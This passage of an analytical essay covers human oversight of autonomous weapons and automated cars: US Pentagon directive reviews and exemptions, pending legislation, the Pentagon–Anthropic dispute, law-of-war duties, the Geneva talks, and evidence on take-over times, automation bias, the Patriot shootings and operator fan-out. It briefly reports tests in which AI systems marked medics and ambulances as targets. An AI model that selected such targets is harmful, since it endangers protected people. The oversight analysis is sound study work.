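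The controls must also be clear to a trained operator. They must show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, display the weapon's status, and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off.

Tests must be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts, and be designed to reveal unexpected behaviour. The directive requires developers to reduce failures that cause unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but sets no maximum error rate. It specifies that reaching these levels does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single mistake. Later changes to the software need more tests, yet the directive also requires that developers can reprogram a weapon's AI rapidly. Both requirements are sensible,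 but they are hard to meet together when an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the types of target requires a new review.

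Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles, are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include some kinds of jamming.

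The exemption for defending a ship is easy to justify. If radar detects ten missiles ten kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, they arrive in 33 seconds. An operator who had to approve each shot would have about three seconds per missile. It makes more sense for the operator to watch the system and stop it if it targets something else. A gun that defended the ship by shooting at people would not qualify, because the exemption covers only weapons that target equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

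The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 includes a provision on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

People outside the Pentagon cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Just Security infers that the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. It found no reports to the contrary, but no direct statement from the Pentagon either. This may be why so many people believe that a ban exists. Keeping a person in charge of selecting targets is the simplest way to avoid the review, so US practice can look like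 a ban even though the policy allows such weapons to be approved.

### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one internally.

The memorandum could support either a looser directive or a stricter one. It calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A drone that cuts its radio link in flight does not meet that definition unless fixing its software after the flight counts as corrective action.

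Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger US troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version speeds up deployment, shortens testing or limits commanders' judgement. The worry about testing is reasonable, since thousands of realistic trials take time and are an obvious thing to cut under a deadline.

The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision schedule. It argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. This would cover the software that ranks video feeds and suggests targets, which the current definitions mostly miss. But three very senior officials might then have to review a great deal of ordinary software, so the new definition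 would need a threshold.

The Pentagon has updated its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg examined the internal documents in June 2026 and reported that AI is expected to have a more important role. Life.ru, a Russian news site, announced in the headline of its summary that the Pentagon would entrust AI with choosing targets, but a more important role need not go that far. It could mean that software sorts more of the intelligence while a person still selects every target, or that weapons select their own, which would normally need the senior review.

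The new Autonomous Warfare Command may affect practice as much as either document. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not arrive.

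The command's stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces that are cheap and can grow quickly. That mission doesn't change who approves an attack. Under the 2023 directive, commanders must still use each weapon in the way the Pentagon tested and approved. But an organization responsible for deploying drones fast will probably press for faster reviews.

### The Senate committee's text

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, whereas only Congress can change a law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the 2027 defence bill and made parts of it more specific. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions, which compare with the directive as follows:

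| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase, and weapons must allow operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | Steps to switch off functions; the weapon stops or asks if it can't keep within its limits | Methods to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
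| Failures | Data collection and monitoring after deployment | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The repository may be the most useful addition. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they reveal a weakness sooner. A shared record of them would let the navy learn from a case where an army drone almost attacked the wrong truck.

Requirements for supervision and termination would be harder to apply. Read strictly, they would rule out a drone with no radio link, because nobody could supervise it or call it off. The committee probably did not intend this, since it largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapon may comply if it has a link at launch, even if jamming later blocks it. Record-keeping would also be difficult, because a drone that explodes on impact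 destroys whatever it has stored. It would have to transmit its reasons for choosing a target before it hits.

The bill would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might not have enough staff to do the tests.

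These provisions will bind the Pentagon only if both houses agree on them and the president signs the bill. In early December, Congress was still debating the bill's contents, and it is unclear how much of the committee's text will remain.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits on how an army uses its software, though the army may contest them. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions".

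The Pentagon argues that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a private company should not have a veto. The June memorandum made this policy. It requires the government to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with limited exceptions. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, so using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

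The Pentagon is right that a commander cannot rely on software that its maker might switch off during an operation. But declining to sell a product for a purpose is different from keeping the ability to switch it off, and the Pentagon can buy from other companies. "Any lawful use" could also include an autonomous weapon that Anthropic would not supply, since US policy does not ban such weapons and one could pass the senior review. Part of the dispute is a factual question about reliability, which the tests that the directive requires could help to answer.

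### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war largely determines whether a use of force is lawful. The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow that law, but does not explain it. The fullest statement of the law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the core of the three duties described here as binding.

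*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objects. A civilian truck can become a military object if the enemy uses it to carry ammunition and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In the earlier example of a road with 1,000 vehicles, a vehicle the software flagged had a 39 per cent chance of being military. The law sets no minimum percentage, but an attacker who knew that figure and attacked every flagged vehicle would find it hard to argue that they had followed the rule of distinction.

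*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, regardless of the outcome. Suppose software estimates that destroying a truck carries a one in ten chance of killing a passer-by. That risk might be acceptable if the truck is about to launch missiles at a town, but excessive if it is carrying spare tyres.

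Software can help estimate how many people are near a target, but valuing the military advantage of attacking it is much harder. A self-driving car can use one fixed penalty for a collision on every street. The right weight for military advantage, however, depends on the target's role in the operation, so someone who knows the plan has to supply it.

*Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose a weapon and a time that reduce the harm to civilians. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

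This last duty does not require every weapon to be recallable, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while some drones can search for far longer, which leaves more time for a school bus to arrive. If nobody is watching the drone's video, the bus will not become apparent to anyone. The commander then has to rely on the software to recognize it, or set limits on area and time that make such a change unlikely.

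### Meaningful control or appropriate judgement

These duties fall on people and states, because a court cannot put software on trial. Governments disagree about how closely a person must be involved in each attack. Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security calls both phrases ambiguous.

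The best argument for meaningful control is that proportionality and precaution both concern a particular attack at a particular time. An engineer who trained the software a year earlier could not have weighed the harm to a family walking past during the attack. On this view, someone must know enough about the target and its surroundings to make that judgement, have time to make it, and be accountable for the result. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses meaningful control together with limits built into the design and oversight throughout a weapon's life, which suggests that control at the moment of attack is not enough by itself.

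Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar case from experience. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. But he argues that software cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, where a child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

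His story also supports the main objection to meaningful control, which is that human control does not ensure a good decision. Ramos was well trained and had good information, but he still made the wrong decision. The weak reviewer in the road example likewise had full control over every attack and approved many on civilian vehicles. But Ramos's story does show the value of accountability. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision, so the army knew whom to question and whose reasoning to examine.

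Ramos is less persuasive when he says that the problem is not one of data or computing power. Civilians would be safer with whichever made fewer fatal mistakes, a person or software, even though software may only calculate probabilities and not understand what a child is. Which is safer depends on error rates in real streets, and nobody can work those out by philosophical argument. The burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to remove the person, particularly after the tests in which leading AI systems marked medics and ambulances as targets.

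The case for "appropriate" judgement is that weapons and surroundings differ too much for one rule. The United States told the UN in 2016 that its phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. A person can add much more in a crowded street than in the three seconds available for each missile approaching a ship, when there are also few civilians in the air nearby. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and over open ocean, so his position is closer to the American one than his title suggests.

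The objection is that a standard which adapts to every situation may forbid nothing. The armed forces decide for themselves what level of human judgement is appropriate, and the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever found that a weapon allowed too little.

The attack near Chasiv Yar that a Ukrainian developer described could meet one of the two standards and fail the other. By his account, people chose only the area and the time. The attack would clearly fail a test of meaningful control, because nobody could see who was in the area when the drones struck. Someone could defend it as appropriate judgement if the commanders had good evidence that no civilians were left. That defence would be much weaker if the drones searched for an hour instead of ten minutes, or if the area included a village.

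Limits on targets, area and time would therefore probably matter more than which of the two phrases governments choose. The directive's exemptions already include similar limits, since they allow only equipment as a target and require an operator who can intervene. Governments could write such limits into a treaty without agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security. The member states agreed to something much weaker than a ban at a conference in Geneva in November 2026.

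Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Guardian account, reports that an all-night session broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The states then adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

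More than 100 states had wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The Guardian attributes the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both Russian and American opposition. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that both countries were trying to block binding rules.

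The new mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the discussion, but it also lets either of them block the result. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. This could produce a strict text quickly, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including several of those building the most advanced weapons.

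Under Ukraine's stated policy, a person should make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be at risk. The American directive has no such rule. But Ukraine's policy would still allow unsupervised attacks wherever the army believes that no civilians or surrendering soldiers are present, although soldiers can surrender on any battlefield. The drone that the former defence minister says Ukraine tested in Crimea had no radio link, so no operator could have noticed someone trying to surrender.

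## Whether a supervisor can change the outcome

Most of the rules on driving and weapons assume that a person supervising a machine can affect what it does. That person needs enough time, enough information, a means of intervening and a readiness to disagree with the machine. A supervisor who lacks any of these may be unable to change the outcome. The safety driver in Tempe had a brake pedal but was not watching the road. The instructor who radioed his unconscious F-16 student could not control the jet, even though he knew what was wrong.

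### Take-over time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies gave 520 average take-over times, each measured from a request or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 91 metres in that time, and it needs another 69 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

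The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the mean is a poor guide to how long any particular driver will take. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, but on the road a dangerous takeover may be someone's first in months. Drivers averaged 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency and 2.25 in urgent ones, so part of the 2.72 seconds is time they chose to take rather than time they needed to react.

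Nearly all of these studies used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, though the drivers were probably trained testers expecting trouble. Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the mean, because a minority of drivers take much longer. They would prefer the car to predict how long its driver needs and add a margin, but not too large a one, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

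*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times were associated with sharper manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, because a driver with only two seconds to avoid a collision has to act quickly and is also more likely to crash.

At Level 2, drivers often have to act without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off.

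In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

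These figures show that the danger often peaks after a person has taken control, so a supervisor needs time for the car to respond as well as time to react. They don't show that the drivers made matters worse, since braking takes time to work and nobody knows what the system would have done. The data leave out drivers who missed a hazard and never took over.

### Attention

A driver can respond in 2.72 seconds only if they notice the request or the hazard. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2024. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups became more distracted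 as they got used to the system, while the third was highly distracted from the start.

In a second IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Many soon learned when the warnings would come. A driver with a free hand can nudge the wheel without knowing what is ahead. The sample was small, and newer Tesla software also watches the driver's face.

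More recent evidence supports this. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants looked at a tablet more often during automated than manual driving. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports dozens of cases in the United States and Canada of owners falling asleep while using the system. We can't calculate a rate without the number of trips, but the cases show that the monitoring sometimes fails to keep a driver awake. Some owners use the system for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and remain legally responsible throughout. They get little practice for an emergency because they drive manually on only one trip in 20.

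Carmakers can also make drivers more or less willing to intervene. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Teslarati that systems that switch off may discourage drivers from stepping in. Each pair includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone probably doesn't explain the difference in drivers' willingness to intervene. But her evidence is a survey of owners, who may not do what they say they would.

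### Deferring to the machine

An attentive supervisor also has to be willing to overrule the machine. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* means relying on it too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's.

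In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could keep or change their answer, and they changed 23 per cent of the answers they received advice on. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it slightly too much, though the differences are modest.

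The 23 per cent includes people who sensibly corrected a mistake, so it does not measure misplaced trust. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take the advice. The design may understate deference in real operations, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using targeting software may see its suggestion first.

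Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed to the wrong answer in about 8 per cent of the easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in about 18 per cent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably doesn't explain the gap. As an army would want, the cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

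Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people more often trusted the AI too little than too much. They probably overstate the distrust. Their figure for the cadets covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it seems to include rounds where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

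Trusting an automated system too little can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The Patriot shootings

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles trusted their system too much during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week another Patriot hit a US Navy jet, killing the pilot, according to SpaceNews.

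The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, and called this a "substantial success". The two assessments are consistent, because nine missiles and two friendly aircraft make 11 engagements, and two out of 11 is 18 per cent.

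MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Iraq fired few missiles while allied aircraft flew constantly, so even a low rate of false alarms could make a large share of the identified targets wrong, as in the example of military vehicles on a civilian road. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft also failed, removing information that could have contradicted the software.

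Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy pilot's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Having more reviewers did not help the pilot. If all three groups relied on the same faulty data, their agreement added very little evidence that they were right.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, who led the army's later work on operators' vigilance, attributes the shootings to a complicated mix of human and machine failures, so deference alone is not to blame. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the army's researchers recommended more expert crews and automation that gives operators effective control. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes.

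### How many machines one person can supervise

Even an alert and sceptical supervisor has a limited amount of attention to divide among machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) uses the two to estimate an operator's *fan-out*:

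$$\text{machines per person}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1$$

If a survey drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage five, because four keep flying while the operator attends to the fifth.

Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistance agent on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, the formula gives a neglect time of 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes, so each car could ask for help at most about once every 21 minutes, even if the agents worked without a pause. If a request takes two minutes, each car could ask about once every 84 minutes. Nobody outside Waymo can check whether its cars stay within these limits, because the company keeps the number of requests secret.

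These averages don't apply when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. If a fifth of the 3,000 cars requested help at the same moment, the 70 or so agents would have 600 requests to handle, and the last cars would wait four minutes before an agent started on their requests.

The formula also shows why a remote assistant cannot replace an attentive driver. If a car might need someone to brake within two seconds, its neglect time is two seconds. With an interaction time of 30 seconds, one person can supervise only 1.07 cars. Senator Markey's office reasonably wants much stricter safeguards for remote assistance when nobody is at the wheel.

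Fan-out is only a rough guide. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest useful team also depends on how much the two times vary and on which robot the operator helps first. That team was always at least as large as the formula predicted. But the simulated robots were surveying an area, so waiting mainly slowed coverage, whereas a taxi that waits in traffic can block an ambulance. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a new model that they say is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

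A person reviewing targets from too many machines may make hasty decisions instead of letting a queue build up. If 20 drones each find a possible target every five minutes, a single reviewer has 15 seconds for each one. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer one handled about 100 times as many. Much of the work saved was probably collecting and sorting data, but people may also have had less time to judge each target.

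### Approval, veto and advance limits

A supervisor can approve each action beforehand, veto an action under way, or set limits before the machine starts. The three methods differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing:

| Method | If the supervisor does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine waits | It is slow, and approving can become a habit |
| Veto | The machine acts | The supervisor must notice the problem in time and have a working link |
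| Advance limits | The machine acts within the limits | The limits may not cover something that nobody foresaw |

Suppose a supervisor examines 60 per cent of a machine's proposals and spots 90 per cent of the errors in those. If the machine acts unless the supervisor vetoes a proposal, 46 of every 100 wrong proposals go ahead, because the supervisor never examined 40 and misjudged six. If the machine needs approval and the supervisor leaves unexamined proposals unanswered, only six go ahead, but 40 of every 100 good proposals also have to wait. If the supervisor approves whatever they haven't examined, 46 wrong proposals go ahead again. Requiring approval therefore protects people only if the supervisor withholds it from proposals they haven't examined.

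Requiring a person's approval suits decisions where waiting is safe, such as whether to attack a parked truck. A ship under missile attack needs a system that fires unless a person vetoes it, because a missed approval could sink the ship. The Patriot crews faced both kinds of situation with the same equipment. They might have done better if it had fired automatically only during a large missile attack and required approval for each shot at other times.

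Limits set in advance don't need a supervisor's attention at the moment of action, and they still apply when a communication link fails. They work best combined with one of the other methods, as with the five-minute limit on approval in the tank formation example.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

A supervisor, like an automatic check, can add more mistakes than they remove. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor corrects 70 of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the 9,900 good decisions, so the total rises to 129. If the machine had made 500 mistakes, a supervisor who corrected mistakes and overruled good decisions at the same rates would have cut the total to 245. Someone who improves a poor machine's results may therefore make a very good machine's results worse. The supervisor may also become less careful as the machine improves.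 Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Developers may also rely on a supervisor to make up for a weaker machine, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay.

The case for keeping a supervisor is strongest where some mistakes are much worse than others. If the machine in the example is proposing attacks, wrongly refusing a strike often does little harm, because the crew may get another chance, while a wrong strike can kill a family. If a wrong strike counts as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the unsupervised machine scores 1,000 and the supervised one 399 (lower is better), although the supervised one makes more mistakes in total. People can also recognize dangers that no developer anticipated, as an attentive operator probably would have in Tempe.

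Supervision also makes someone answerable for the result, which gives that person a reason to look carefully. But it is unfair to blame a reviewer who had 15 seconds and no other source of information. Kahn and colleagues point out that if army commanders write procedures instructing staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from those commanders. The same reasoning applies to a company that employs too few remote assistants.

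### Measuring what a supervisor adds

The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision, because a supervisor who rarely steps in may have a reliable machine or may not be paying attention. A better test is to plant cases with known answers, as Horowitz and Kahn did, and count both the errors a supervisor misses and the correct decisions they overrule. The planted cases have to be rare and realistic, or supervisors will learn to look for them.

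Developers can also replay each intervention in simulation without the person to see whether the machine would have caused harm. In a related study, Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving before a takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead loomed larger and faster than it would have under the simulated human. This suggests that drivers were responding to a real difference between the car's driving and their own, but it doesn't show that they prevented any crashes.

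The slowest 5% of a supervisor's response times matter more than the mean. Response time should include the time until the danger stops growing, not just until someone touches the wheel. For a fleet, the equivalent measure is the longest wait for a response during its worst hour.

The most direct test would be to randomly assign decisions to the same machine with or without a supervisor, then compare the harm. A taxi company could do this for minor choices, such as where to stop for a passenger. An army could not ethically do it with live weapons, so it would have to rely on exercises, in which crews know that their mistakes won't kill anyone.
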